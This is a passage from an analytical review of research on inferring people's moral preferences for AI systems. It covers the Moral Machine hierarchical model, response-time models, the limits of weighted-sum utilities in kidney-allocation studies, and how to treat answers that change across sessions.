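| Full model | 18 abstract features | Each respondent's own | Yes, through the group norm and Σ |
| Benchmark 1 | 24 original entries | One set for everybody | Yes, all answers count equally |
| Benchmark 2 | 18 abstract features | One set for everybody | Yes, all answers count equally |
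| Benchmark 3 | 18 abstract features | Each respondent's own | No |

The full model and the first two benchmarks became more accurate as the samples grew, but Benchmark 3 did not. Kim and colleagues plot the accuracy rates as curves and interpret the gaps between them, without giving percentages in the text.

Adding 124 people to the sample could hardly have improved Benchmark 3, because it treats every respondent as unrelated to the others and still has only eight answers from each. If a person's answers contain no evidence about a feature, Benchmark 3 leaves that feature's weight at its starting value, whereas the full model estimates it from other respondents' answers. The gap between the two therefore shows how useful other people's answers are.

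Benchmark 2 has the opposite limitation, because it models the average respondent and predicts the same answer for everyone. This strategy works well on this website. Awad and colleagues found that visitors were 49 percentage points more likely to spare the younger characters than the older ones, which in a two-way choice means sparing the younger group about three times in four. Always predicting "save the young" in those dilemmas will be right about that often, without any information about the individual.

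The gap between Benchmark 2 and the full model matters most for recovering a *person's* weights. Kim and colleagues attribute the gap to the individual weights, which seems right, since Benchmark 2 has none. If the gap is small, either the respondents are much alike or eight answers are too few to tell them apart. Only the second explanation would count against the method, and collecting more answers from each person would show which is correct.

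The gap between Benchmarks 1 and 2 shows what the abstract features contribute. Benchmark 1 has separate weights for a man, a woman, an elderly man and an elderly woman. Benchmark 2 builds all four from *male*, *female* and *old*, so it immediately applies whatever it learns about elderly men to elderly women. This saves time, but it assumes that old age makes the same difference for both sexes.

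Any set of weights on the 18 features can be rewritten as weights on the 24 original entries. With enough data, Benchmark 1 should therefore do at least as well as Benchmark 2, and better if respondents treat elderly men and elderly women differently. Abstraction helps a learner that has little data, which is the situation Kim and colleagues care about. They gave the model its features, but suggest that a future version could learn them using statistical methods that don't fix the number of features in advance, much as children have to learn that *old* is a useful category.

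None of the benchmarks removes the correlations while keeping the rest of the hierarchy, so the test can't show whether it helps to know that people who value babies also value pregnant women. The hierarchy's success may come entirely from the simpler step of pulling each person's estimates towards the average.

### Good predictions and correct weights

In the abstract of the published version, Kim and colleagues conclude that the model "rapidly and accurately infers people's preferences". But they tested how well it predicts choices, which is easier than inferring preferences. The three invented respondents would be indistinguishable in any number of dilemmas that set three elderly pedestrians crossing on red against a child and two younger adults in the car. A model could attribute the wrong motives to all three and still predict their answers. The mistake would show only when the car met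 a situation where different motives led to different choices.

Researchers could check the weights more directly by simulating respondents with known weights, having each answer 13 Moral Machine dilemmas, and seeing whether the model recovers the weights. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues did something similar with their artificial society, but their learner had 500 or more observations. For visitors who completed several sessions, researchers could also estimate the weights separately from each session and compare the results. The website also let visitors edit the summary of their decisions to show how important they thought each theme was, and researchers could compare these statements with the inferred weights. Agreement would be reassuring, but disagreement wouldn't necessarily mean the model was wrong, since people may not know why they choose as they do.

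The test also provides little evidence about culture, despite the term "group norm". Kim and colleagues treated each sample of respondents as one group, even though some of its members may have lived on different continents. Pooling their answers helps as long as people generally make similar choices, as they clearly do between a child and a cat. To show that the model had learned a particular society's norm, the researchers would need to predict the answers of Danes, for example, twice, once with a norm learned from other Danes and once with a norm learned from the same number of visitors from anywhere. If the Danish norm predicted better, it would contain something specific to Denmark. National differences in the answers do exist. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) addresses the separate problem of turning many people's answers into one decision, using data from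 1.3 million visitors.

Another limit Kim and colleagues acknowledge is that they fitted and tested the model on dilemmas from the same website. Concepts like *young* and *doctor* apply far beyond road accidents, and the researchers would like to see whether weights learned in one setting predict choices in another. Decisions about who should receive a donated organ would be a natural test. If someone's weight on *young* were very different there, it would be hard to argue that the model had measured a general moral value.

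### Hesitation as evidence

The Moral Machine also records how long visitors take to answer, which provides a more independent check. Kim's 2018 master's thesis, *A computational model of moral learning for autonomous vehicles*, treats response time as an aid to fast learning, along with abstract features and the link between individuals and their society.

People usually take longer to choose between two options when neither is clearly better. If the model's utilities are roughly right, respondents should hesitate most when the two outcomes have similar utilities. To test this, Kim and colleagues took 22,451 judgments by 1,727 respondents in the United States and excluded those that took more than two minutes, since visitors could leave and come back. They inferred each respondent's weights, calculated the chance of swerving in each dilemma, and measured certainty as the distance of this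 chance from 0.5. In the invented example, certainty is 0.39 for the original dilemma and 0.025 for the version with the boy alone in the car.

Respondents were quicker on average when certainty was higher, as predicted. This match is stronger evidence because the researchers estimated the weights from the choices alone, so nothing in the fitting procedure forced the utilities to match the response times.

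But dilemmas with many different characters also take longer to read, and they raise more considerations on both sides, which may bring the utilities closer together. A choice between five people and five dogs is easy to take in and decide. Kim and colleagues don't separate reading time from deciding time, which they could do by comparing dilemmas with the same number and variety of characters. The pattern may also not be specific to morality. *Moral judgments are value-based decisions driven by culturally stable valuations* presents another model that predicts both choices and response times in moral dilemmas, and attributes them to the same general process people use for other value-based decisions.

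Response times can also help to estimate the weights in the first place. A choice on its own shows which option the respondent preferred, and a quick choice suggests that the preference was strong. Kim, Pescetelli and colleagues (2018), in *Hierarchical Drift-Diffusion Model for Moral Dilemma*, combined the two kinds of evidence. A *drift-diffusion model* treats a decision as a running total of noisy evidence for and against each option. The total drifts towards the better option at a speed v, which is higher when the utilities are further apart. The person answers when the total reaches a threshold, a, on either side. In the simplest version of such a model, the formulas are

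P(better option) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2av))

average deciding time = (a / v) × tanh(av)

where tanh is a standard function that rises from 0 towards 1 as av increases. The first formula is the logistic choice rule again, with 2av as the difference in utility. If the threshold is 1, the original dilemma has a drift of 1.05 and takes 0.74 units of time on average. The version with the boy alone has a drift of 0.05 and takes 1.00.

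The second formula helps separate strong preferences from careful answers. Suppose another respondent swerves in only 1.5% of dilemmas like the original one. She may have preferences twice as strong as the first respondent's, which doubles v and cuts the average deciding time to 0.46. Or she may have the same preferences and be twice as cautious, which doubles a and raises the time to 1.85. Her choices would be the same in both cases, but she would take four times as long in the second.

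Kim, Pescetelli and colleagues fitted a model of this type to 6,500 decisions by 500 respondents. They report that it predicted both choices and response times, and that it could separate different sources of uncertainty in the decisions. But 13 response times from an unsupervised website are weak evidence about any one person, because a visitor who takes 90 seconds over a dilemma may be torn or may be distracted.

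Kim and colleagues also suggest using response times to recognise mistakes. If somebody thinks for a long time and then makes a choice that seems wrong, an AI system could infer that the person probably made an error rather than that they have bad values. This would sometimes be sensible, but people are also slow when two things they value conflict, and an unexpected answer may then be a considered one. A system that discounted such answers would ignore people's judgment in the dilemmas they had thought about most.

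## Is a weighted sum a faithful account of moral judgment?

Kim and colleagues interpret a slow answer as a sign that two outcomes have similar utilities. But people may also hesitate because they aren't adding anything up. A weighted sum assumes that considerations add, so that being a child counts for the same amount whatever else is at stake. It also assumes that every value trades against every other at a fixed rate, so that enough of one always makes up for a loss of another. Finally, it assumes that people can judge each case without knowing what happens in the others. The model can predict a person's answers well even if any of these assumptions is false for that person.

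### Do moral considerations add up?

The Moral Machine dataset is large enough for researchers to look directly for judgments that a weighted sum fails to predict. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) uses about 15.2 million judgments in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. Its starting model gives each kind of character a value and adds up the values on each side. It subtracts a penalty from a side's total if saving that side means swerving, and another if the pedestrians on that side are crossing illegally. Unlike the 2018 model, it uses one set of weights for all respondents.

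Agrawal and colleagues then trained a neural network on the same dilemmas. The network can learn combinations of features that no researcher thought of, but its thousands of parameters are hard to interpret. They used it to look for gaps in the additive model. Where the two disagreed, the additive model was probably missing some part of how people make moral judgments.

Many of the model's largest errors in predicting the raw answers are noise, so the researchers did not rely on those errors alone. In one dilemma, over 99% of 649 people chose to kill four humans and save a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, only 11% to 26% chose to kill the humans. The network predicted 17% for the first dilemma, in line with the similar ones.

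The largest disagreements involved a human crossing illegally in front of the car and an animal crossing legally on the other side. In the additive model, the combined penalties for swerving and crossing illegally outweighed the difference in value between the human and the animal. In one such dilemma, the model predicted that 70% of people would kill the human, but only 30% did. People seemed to follow a rule that humans come before animals, regardless of the traffic light. Agrawal and colleagues added this rule, then similar ones for other comparisons, such as young against old, and finally rules that apply only when several conditions hold at once.

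| Model | Judgments predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Penalties for swerving and illegal crossing only | 63.0% |
| Values of the characters only | 71.9% |
| Values and penalties | 75.6% |
| With six match-up rules | 76.0% |
| With further match-ups and combined conditions | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Most common answer to each dilemma | 80.4% |

All the added rules together improved accuracy by only 1.2 percentage points, so a weighted sum works well on average. But its predictions are off by 40 points in some dilemmas, which matters for a machine that has to act in them. A model that gives everyone the same answer can't get much beyond 80% accuracy (last row), because people disagree. Giving individuals their own weights may therefore improve predictions more than adding rules does.

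Some of these errors may also come from pooling people's answers. If half of the visitors have one set of weights and half have another, their combined answers generally won't fit any single weighted sum, even if each visitor's own answers fit one perfectly. One of the team's follow-up experiments is less open to this objection. It adds another woman to each side of a choice between a girl and an old woman. In the team's additive model, the added women cancel out, whatever weights a person has.

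People mostly treated the two dilemmas alike when the girl was crossing legally or there was no signal. When the girl's side was crossing illegally, they penalised it more if it included an adult. Presumably they excused a child for not understanding the rules, but not an adult. Ten of the experiment's twelve comparisons came out as predicted. Kim and colleagues' model counts the offence once per person, so it would predict that a second offender matters on either side, but people showed little sign of this on the old woman's side.

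Another of the experiments found an exception to the rule that humans come first. When the alternative was a dog, people saved criminals 11% to 28% less often than they saved other humans. A model needs to include this exception to predict people's answers, but whether a car should adopt it is a separate question.

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, looked for failures of addition in individuals. Their participants chose which of two patients should get a kidney, and the researchers fitted a separate model to each participant. In this model, a person first edits each feature and then adds up the edited values:

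P(choose A) = σ[h₁(A) + h₂(A) + … − h₁(B) − h₂(B) − …]

Here h₁(A) is the edited value of patient A's first feature, and σ is an S-shaped function such as the logistic. If every edit multiplies a feature by a constant, the result is an ordinary weighted sum. But a person might ignore a feature, count it only above a threshold, or give each extra unit less value than the last.

Cousins and colleagues derive this form from a few assumptions about choice. The assumption that matters most for addition is that the separate effects of changing two features determine the effect of changing both. This fails for someone who cares about a patient's dependents only if the patient is young. They therefore also propose a version in which the edit to one feature can depend on the value of another.

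Suppose a participant would accept 10 fewer years of life for a patient with one dependent rather than none, but gives no extra weight to a second dependent. A weighted sum fitted to her choices might value each dependent at about five years, which undervalues the first and overvalues the second.

On real choices, though, the new model had almost no advantage in accuracy. The researchers fitted it to 70% of each person's answers and tested it on the rest. In a study of 15 people, it predicted 90% of choices correctly, the same as a plain weighted sum. In a study of 40 people, it predicted 90% and the weighted sum 89%. The new model was clearly ahead (89% against 85%) only for five simulated decision-makers programmed to follow rules of thumb that people had described in interviews.

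Comparing predictions can do little to show which model describes a person better, as the results for one real participant illustrate. According to the new model, this person gave much more credit for a first dependent than for a second, and cared about years of life gained only when the patient had no dependents. This description is far more specific than a list of weights, but the new model predicted 78% of the person's choices and the weighted sum predicted 76%. That gap is smaller than the variation between test runs, so it is only weak evidence for the extra detail, which may still be right.

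*Morality is Contextual* (Morlat, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) departs further from a single set of weights. It starts from the fact that people may blame an act in one setting and support it in another. In the study, 101 people judged a total of 300 short scenarios covering six kinds of act, including stealing, lying for self-interest and killing to protect. In one scenario, a farmer shoots a stranger walking towards his barn late at night, and 59% of those who judged it supported him.

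Their program groups scenarios about the same act into "moral contexts", each containing scenarios that people judged in similar proportions. A language model then lists features that distinguish the contexts, such as an armed attacker. The program learns how much each feature counts towards each context, assigns a scenario to the best-matching context, and predicts that context's most common judgment.

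The program agreed with the majority in about 60% of scenarios, compared with about 30% when the same language models judged the scenarios directly. Random guessing among three answers would get 33%, so the direct judgments are a weak baseline. A single weighted sum over the same features would be a more informative one. The program also still uses addition, since it sums feature weights to choose a context, but how much a feature counts changes with the context.

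### Does every value have a price?

A list of choices doesn't show how people reached them, so Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, asked 20 people in the United States to explain their reasoning about who should get a kidney. Each participant first discussed which facts about a patient matter, then thought aloud through three comparisons, each between two patients. The descriptions covered years of life gained, dependents, obesity, working hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list and serious crimes.

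Half of the participants used thresholds or otherwise weighed features nonlinearly. Some considered only whether a patient had dependents, not how many, and one explained that the suffering is enormous whether one child or two might lose a parent. Others counted waiting time only once it reached five to ten years, which the interviewers had told them was the average life expectancy on dialysis. The model by Cousins and colleagues can represent both patterns.

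Other habits are harder to represent as a weighted sum. One participant gave waiting time more weight in the third comparison than in the second, because the patients were more alike in other respects. A model that scores each patient separately can't generally reproduce a weight that depends on how much the two patients differ. Some participants doubted that it was fair to consider certain facts at all, and suggested using them only to break ties. A fact used that way can't be traded off against the others, because no amount of it makes up for even a small disadvantage elsewhere.

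Several people ranked the features instead of weighing them. One looked at years of life first and considered dependents "only if the first factor is close". This sounds sensible, but it can lead in a circle. Suppose a gap of three years counts as close, and there are three patients:

| Patient | Years of life gained | Dependents |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 0 |
| B | 9 | 1 |
| C | 6 | 2 |

Someone with this rule prefers B to A, because the years are close and B has a dependent. For the same reason, she prefers C to B. But she prefers A to C, because a gap of six years is too large to count as close. A utility function would have to give B a higher number than A, C a higher number than B, and A a higher number than C, which is impossible.

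Three comparisons per person were too few to show whether anyone really chooses in circles, such as picking A over B, B over C, and C over A. A person who noticed the circle might also want to revise her rule. Cousins and colleagues exclude circular choices by assumption because they are modelling how people would ideally decide. That is a reasonable aim, but their model therefore can't show how often people fall short of the ideal.

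Moral trade-offs can nevertheless be orderly. In *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent…*, Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022) used a wartime dilemma in which killing some civilians would save a larger number of soldiers. They varied how many people had to die to save others, and participants could choose either extreme or a compromise. Participants did choose compromises, and their answers satisfied the standard axioms of rational choice.

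This is good evidence that a utility function can describe some moral trade-offs, but it counts against fixed rates. Suppose each civilian death saves the same number of soldiers, each soldier saved adds a constant value, and each civilian killed subtracts a constant value. The best choice is then always to kill either as many civilians as the dilemma allows or none. Someone who prefers a compromise must have a rate that changes, for example because each further civilian death weighs more than the last. The kidney interviews also asked people to weigh six considerations of different kinds, which may be harder to do coherently than weighing lives against lives.

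### Can people judge each case alone?

A parent with one slice of cake and two children will want to know who got the last slice yesterday, which the parent can't learn from today's slice or from how hungry each child is.

People also look beyond the individual case when they ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020), in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, describe a lake where 20 holidaymakers fish and a powerful new hook goes on sale. Fewer than three people can use the hook without harm, but the fish population collapses if more than seven do. John would like to use it, and nobody else is going to.

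John's own use would leave nobody worse off, so it is acceptable under a sum over its consequences. Levine and colleagues propose that people instead compare two imagined outcomes, one in which everyone who wants to use the hook feels free to do so, and one in which nobody does. On this account, John's act is less acceptable if many others want to use the hook, even though they won't.

Levine and colleagues found evidence of this reasoning in both adults and children. In one study, they offered adults several explanations of why such acts are wrong. The explanation that the outcome would be bad if everyone did the same was judged convincing in 77% of responses, compared with 20% for the explanation that the act harmed someone. The researchers don't claim that most moral judgment works this way. A weighted sum could include the imagined outcome as a feature, but the learner would need to know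 how many other people are tempted, and a description of John's choice alone doesn't include that.

A deeper problem arises when people care about how a rule treats others across several cases. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) study people who answer one dilemma at a time so that a machine can learn a rule for deciding many. They prove that the usual models, which score each option and compare the scores with a logistic or similar function, implicitly assume that everything a person cares about applies to each case separately and that the person is never truly undecided.

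Take two dilemmas, each with a choice between sparing group A and sparing group B, and suppose someone wants each group spared once. The machine could follow any of four rules:

| Spared in dilemma 1 | Spared in dilemma 2 | Value to her |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0 |
| A | B | 1 |
| B | A | 1 |
| B | B | 0 |

If she is asked about dilemma 1 alone, she wants the machine to spare B if it will spare A in dilemma 2, and A if it will spare B there. She has equally strong reasons for either answer, and the same is true when she is asked about dilemma 2. If she has to answer, she might as well toss a coin each time. Half the time, she will name the same group twice, and a learner that takes her answers at face value will then spare that group in both dilemmas, which is what she wanted to avoid.

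Asking her again doesn't help, because her answers average out to 50–50 and she appears to have no preference. Any other preference she has, however weak, then determines what the machine learns. Suppose 90% of what she cares about is sparing each group once, and the other 10% is loyalty to group A, which includes her family. Her answers lean towards A in both dilemmas, so the machine learns to spare A twice. By her own values, that rule scores 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Sparing each group once would score 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.

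Flanigan and Si call a priority *inseparable* if what it favours in one case can depend on what the rule does in others. They prove that, in the perfectly balanced example, her answers look just like those of someone who cares only about family, apart from the amount of noise, so no learner can recover her wish from any number of questions of this kind.

Wanting a less even split does affect her answers, but they can mislead the learner. Suppose she wants A spared 55% of the time and B 45%. Sparing A too rarely is then slightly worse than sparing B too rarely, so she leans towards sparing A in every dilemma. A learner that treats each dilemma separately would conclude that it should always spare A.

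The proof assumes that when she answers one question, she weighs equally everything the machine might do in the other dilemmas. If she knows it will spare A in dilemma 2, she can answer the question about dilemma 1 at once. She could also choose between whole rules, such as "spare A both times" and "spare each group once". The problem therefore lies largely in the questions. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to describe their priorities in words and using those descriptions to interpret their answers, but they haven't tested how well this works.

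Some people in the kidney interviews may have had this kind of concern when they worried that counting dependents would be unfair to people without children. A rule that gives a small bonus for having dependents puts childless patients at a disadvantage every time, even though the bonus may look harmless in a single comparison.

### Torn or indifferent?

Someone may be unable to choose between saving her mother and saving 1,000 strangers because both matter greatly to her. She may also be unable to say whether a trolley should hit an old sandwich or a plastic bag, because she cares about neither. A weighted sum represents both cases the same way, as a difference close to zero between the two options' scores.

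Flanigan and Si keep a separate tally for each option. Suppose the tallies are 0.45 for the mother and 0.40 for the strangers, and 0.02 for the sandwich and 0.01 for the bag. The difference is small in both choices, at 0.05 and 0.01, but the totals are 0.85 and 0.03. In their terms, a person is *indifferent* when the total is too low for the choice to matter to her, and in *conflict* when the total is high but the difference is a small part of it.

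Keswani and colleagues also reread the transcripts of the kidney interviews for signs of indecision, and found that 18 of the 20 participants showed at least one. One person chose a patient and then said, "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision." The count probably overstates how often people are torn, because it includes hedging and self-correction, which are common in ordinary speech. The researchers had also picked two of the three comparisons because earlier participants had found them difficult and changed their answers.

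Flanigan and Si simulated a questionnaire that forces people to choose even when they are undecided. The simulated people had five priorities, and when undecided they tossed a coin, went by their most important priority, or favoured the patient most like themselves. The learner's estimates of their weights were wrong by 14% to 24% of the largest possible error. Its decisions were much better, losing on average at most 2.6% of the value at stake, but in the worst case they lost between 17% and 39%.

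Letting people say that they can't decide avoids this distortion, and it can also reduce the number of questions needed. Suppose someone must choose between a patient with one more dependent and a patient who would gain 10 more years of life. If she picks the first, her choice shows only that she values one more dependent above 10 more years. If she can't decide, her answer shows that the two are worth about the same to her, which narrows down her weights much further.

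In one simulation with a moderate amount of indecision, a learner that accepted undecided answers brought its total error below 0.05 after about 25 questions, on a scale where the worst possible error is 2. A learner that forced a choice still had an error of 0.16 after 100 questions. One that threw away the undecided answers had an error of 0.34. Having people say which kind of indecision they felt made almost no difference. The forced-choice learner did better only when people were undecided about nearly everything.

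These results come entirely from simulated people, who reported their indecision honestly. Real people might answer "I can't decide" to avoid thinking. The learner also picked its own questions, and allowing that answer might help less with a fixed questionnaire. An experiment with real people could randomly offer some of them an "I can't decide" option and then test how well each group's estimated weights predict later choices.

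### Where a weighted sum is good enough

The main practical argument for weighted sums is that they need little data. In the tests by Agrawal and colleagues, the additive models predicted well from small samples and hardly improved with larger ones, whereas the neural network did poorly until it had a great many judgments. Adding interactions between features also increases the amount of data needed. A simple description of a Moral Machine dilemma allows more than 11,000 three-way combinations of features, and a learner with eight answers from each person can't estimate a weight for every combination.

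Weighted sums are also easy to interpret and extend. After four rounds of added rules, the additive model matched the neural network's accuracy, and each of its weights still had a recognisable meaning. The 2017 theory's penalty for forbidden acts is a similar added term. When a simple sum fails, there is therefore often reason to add a term and keep the rest of the model.

This defence succeeds when the aim is to predict typical choices in a familiar kind of dilemma. The kidney data support it, since plain weights did as well as or nearly as well as a model designed around people's actual habits. The defence is less convincing when someone reads the weights as a person's reasons. The participant who cared about years of life only when a patient had no dependents could have looked over the weights and approved them without learning that the weighted sum left out this condition.

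Adding terms also helps only if someone knows which terms to add. Agrawal and colleagues used millions of judgments and a neural network to discover that people put humans before animals, a principle most visitors could have stated themselves. If a person wants each group spared once across a series of dilemmas, no additional weight on the features of a single dilemma can represent that.

Keswani and colleagues showed the people in their kidney interviews five descriptions of how people decide, and many said that weighing the features and adding them up came closest to their own method. When the interviewers asked for the weights, participants could say only which features mattered more. They also often seemed to confuse how they had decided with the policy they would recommend. A weighted sum may be closer to how people think a hospital should decide than to how they decide themselves. If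 so, researchers should show people the rule their answers imply, including what it does across many cases, and ask whether they would accept it.

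## What should a system learn when people's answers change?

Asking people whether they accept the rule behind their answers works only if their answers follow one rule. But people shown the same two kidney patients a few days apart sometimes choose a different one. A system should drop the old answer if the person has changed her mind, but keep both answers and treat the difference as noise if she made a mistake or could have chosen either patient.

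### The same patients, days apart

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) measured how often people's answers change. Participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney, based on eight features such as dependents, life years gained and past violent crimes. They did 60 comparisons a session for up to five sessions, about 45 hours apart on average. Six comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the features and patients in a new order each time so that people wouldn't recognise them.

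The analysis covers the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid answers in at least three sessions. People who come back for a third 22-minute survey are probably more careful than most, so the results may understate how much answers vary.

*Response stability* is the share of times a person gives her usual answer to a repeated comparison. If she chooses patient A four times out of six, her stability is 67% and her instability is the remaining 33%. Average instability ranged from 6% to 20%. It was lowest when seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other, and higher when the features were evenly split. These figures are weaker evidence of consistency than they seem, because the usual answer is by definition the more common one. Even someone who answered all six times by tossing a coin would have an average instability of only about 34%.

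Inconsistent answers limit how accurate any fixed model can be. Because it always gives the same answer to the same comparison, it can match at most four of this person's six answers, however much data it has. A model that follows her changes might do better or worse, depending on the order of her answers. The table counts correct predictions for her last five answers.

| Her six answers | Always predict A | Predict her previous answer |
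|---|---|---|
| A A A A B B | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| A B A A B A | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The first sequence looks like a change of mind and the second like wavering, but response stability is 67% for both.

### Did the weights move?

To look for changes in how people decided, Keswani and colleagues also measured *model stability*. They fitted a separate logistic model to each session's answers and checked how often two sessions' models made the same prediction about 10,000 random pairs of patients. They then corrected for chance:

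model stability = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two models that agree on 85% of pairs, and would agree on 50% by chance, score 0.35 / 0.5 = 0.7.

Sixty answers give only a rough estimate of eight weights, so models from two sessions would disagree somewhat even if the person's weights hadn't changed. Models from sessions further apart agreed less, which is better evidence of change, but the correlation was weak (−0.12).

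Keswani and colleagues argue that unstable answers are more than random noise, because they were more common when a person found the comparison difficult, used many features or took longer to decide. But the link with difficulty could arise even if the person's feature weights stayed fixed. A softmax model with fixed weights departs from its usual answer 12% of the time when the options' utilities differ by 2, and 38% of the time when they differ by 0.5.

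The study repeated comparisons both within and between sessions, which helps separate noise from changes in people's views. When someone answers the same comparison differently within one session, the cause is probably noise. If their answers differ more often between sessions than within them, the excess is a rough measure of how much their views changed. Response stability pools both kinds of repeat, so it can't separate noise from change.

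### Four patterns

The researchers split participants at the median of each measure, which gave four groups:

| Answers | Models | People | What happened over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | They relied more on their most important feature |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | The same, but they began with a more complex mix of features |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | They went on weighing many features, with little change |
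| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | The importance of different features kept shifting |

People in the last group also decided faster than those in the third, which suggests that some were answering less carefully.

Instability made people harder to predict. With a neural network trained on each person's own answers, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the last group than for the first. With GPT-2, an early language model trained on everyone's pooled answers, the gap was 5 points, but GPT-2 predicted worse for all four groups. (The article's introduction gives these gaps as "5-16%", which could be mistaken for relative increases.)

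For the last group, predictions also tended to get worse as more questions passed since training. Constant noise wouldn't cause that. Changing values could, but tiredness seems more likely, because the same thing happened with models trained on the fourth session. The researchers could test those models only on the fifth session, so the errors increased within a single sitting.

### Which changes should count?

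Suppose a participant considers dependents, life years and waiting time in the first session, but only dependents by the fourth. She may have got tired of reading eight lines about each patient, in which case the system should follow her early answers. Or she may have worked out through practice what matters most to her, and then it should follow her later ones. Keswani and colleagues consider both explanations for the first two groups and conclude that they can't tell from choices alone which is correct.

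Changes caused by new information are easier to handle in principle. If someone choosing who gets a transplant learns that patients survive for about five years on average without one, she may start to favour those who have waited longest. Her values may be the same, with only her expectations changed. A system that responded only by raising the weight it thinks she gives to waiting time would make mistakes if a new treatment let people wait safely. It should update its factual beliefs and keep the weight on what she was trying to achieve.

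Social pressure is the hardest case. Someone who changes her answer because her colleagues are watching may change it back when they leave. But in the 2017 theory, people normally get their values from those they care about, so a system that ignored every change with a social cause would ignore most moral learning. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, suggest standards for judging a change whatever its cause. These include that the person endorses the change on reflection, that it rests on good evidence, and that it doesn't result from manipulation. A change caused by a friend's good argument would meet these standards, but one caused by fatigue would not. To apply them, a system would need to know how the change came about, which a list of choices doesn't record.

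Many different reward functions can explain the same behaviour even when a person's values are fixed. If those values can change over time, a learner needs further assumptions to choose between explanations, as *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) discusses. One such assumption is that values rarely change. Without some limit of this kind, a learner could explain the sequence of answers A B A A B A perfectly as four changes in values.

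### Repeats, reasons and second thoughts

Repeating a question after a delay shows whether a change lasts. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) asked 288 people to rate, on a seven-point scale, whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five in each of six dilemmas, and asked again about a week later. On average, 14% of ratings switched sides, typically by about half the length of the scale. Most participants rated the dilemmas a third time after another week, and those who had switched once were more likely to switch again. If they had switched for good reasons, their new ratings should mostly have lasted.

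Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also asked participants whether they had changed their minds after thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them. Those who said yes accounted for only 19% of the reversals between the first two rounds. People can forget why they changed their minds, or never notice that they did, so this figure is uncertain. Still, both results suggest that most changes over a week are noise. They are weak evidence about changes over years, which matter more to a theory of moral learning.

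People's stated reasons can also conflict with their choices. In the kidney study, participants who completed all five sessions scored how much each feature had influenced them. The gap between these scores and the fitted weights was largest among people with stable answers, who said they cared about features that their choices hardly reflected. These people may have overstated how much they considered, or they may have neglected things they do care about. When participants ranked the features instead, the groups didn't clearly differ. The researchers asked only once, at the end, so the scores can't show when or why anyone changed.

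Sometimes people's answers change because they have no opinion on the question. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) studied ratings that people gave to chatbot conversations. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. Another rated a neutral answer about whether a celebrity is a good role model at 87 and then at 54. The second person may have had real reasons for both ratings, since a neutral answer can seem balanced or evasive. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating questions, rewording them and changing their order, because each test can expose a different source of inconsistency.

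They also found that noise doesn't always average out. When people rated how harmful various requests were, less consistent raters gave scores about 13 points lower than more consistent raters did. Leaving out the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Deciding whose answers count as noise can therefore change the values a system learns, though this doesn't show that the consistent raters were right.

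None of these studies had participants review their own conflicting answers, which may provide the most useful kind of evidence. Researchers could show a participant her two answers after a rest, ask which one she stands by and why, and repeat the comparison a month later with new wording. A system would have good reason to follow a change that she can explain and still stands by in the second comparison. The review might itself shape her values, since, as Kanwal and Tran stress, people often form preferences while being asked about them. Researchers could measure this effect by giving the review to a random half of participants.

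### Letting the weights drift

In the 2017 theory, a learner's values change over time, but most methods for estimating a person's weights assume that the weights are constant. Even in the 2017 simulations, the learner revises her own weights but treats those of the people she watches as fixed. Kim and colleagues' model also treats its respondents' weights as fixed. This does little harm when people answer 13 dilemmas in one sitting, but it would be a poor assumption for a system that serves somebody for ten years.

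A simple alternative is to let each weight take a *random walk*:

w(now) = w(before) + step, where step ~ Normal(0, s²)

Here s is the typical size of a change. Researchers have used this method to track how perceptual choices develop in people (*Perceptual confirmation bias and decision bias underlie adaptation to sequential regularities*) and in animals (*Noise-induced hearing loss delays auditory learning*). The animal study estimates s from the data and allows a different value between sessions, which would suit the kidney experiment.

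Suppose the first session puts a participant's weight on dependents at 0.60, and the second session alone suggests 0.30, each give or take 0.10. The best estimate of her current weight depends on s:

| Typical change between sessions (s) | Estimate of her current weight |
|---|---|
| 0 (no drift) | 0.45 |
| 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 0.30 | 0.33 |

With no drift, the two sessions count equally. As s grows, the system counts the newer answers more. Estimating s well takes a lot of data. The animal study had 94,871 choices, while each participant in the kidney study made at most 300, so a system would probably have to assume that people drift at similar rates. Because s measures only how fast the weights move, a random walk can't distinguish a considered change of mind from the shortcuts a person takes when tired.

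Other models make different assumptions about how preferences change. *Right Now, Wrong Then* (2024) gives recent choices more weight and assumes only that the total change in preferences is limited, so it allows sudden shifts. *PEARL* (2026) assumes that preferences settle after a period of change. In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), a person switches between several "preference modes", each with its own reward function. The modes could represent a participant's rested and tired states, but somebody would still have to tell the system which mode to follow.

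A system could also model the learning that causes the change. *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences* (2020) considers people who are still finding out what they like, such as a listener trying a new genre of music. Treating their preferences as settled led to worse inferences. Modelling them as learners usually worked well, even when some details of the assumed learning process were wrong. For moral values, the 2017 theory could supply such a model. A system with information about a person's new friendship could then predict a particular change in weights, and would need less evidence to conclude that it had happened.

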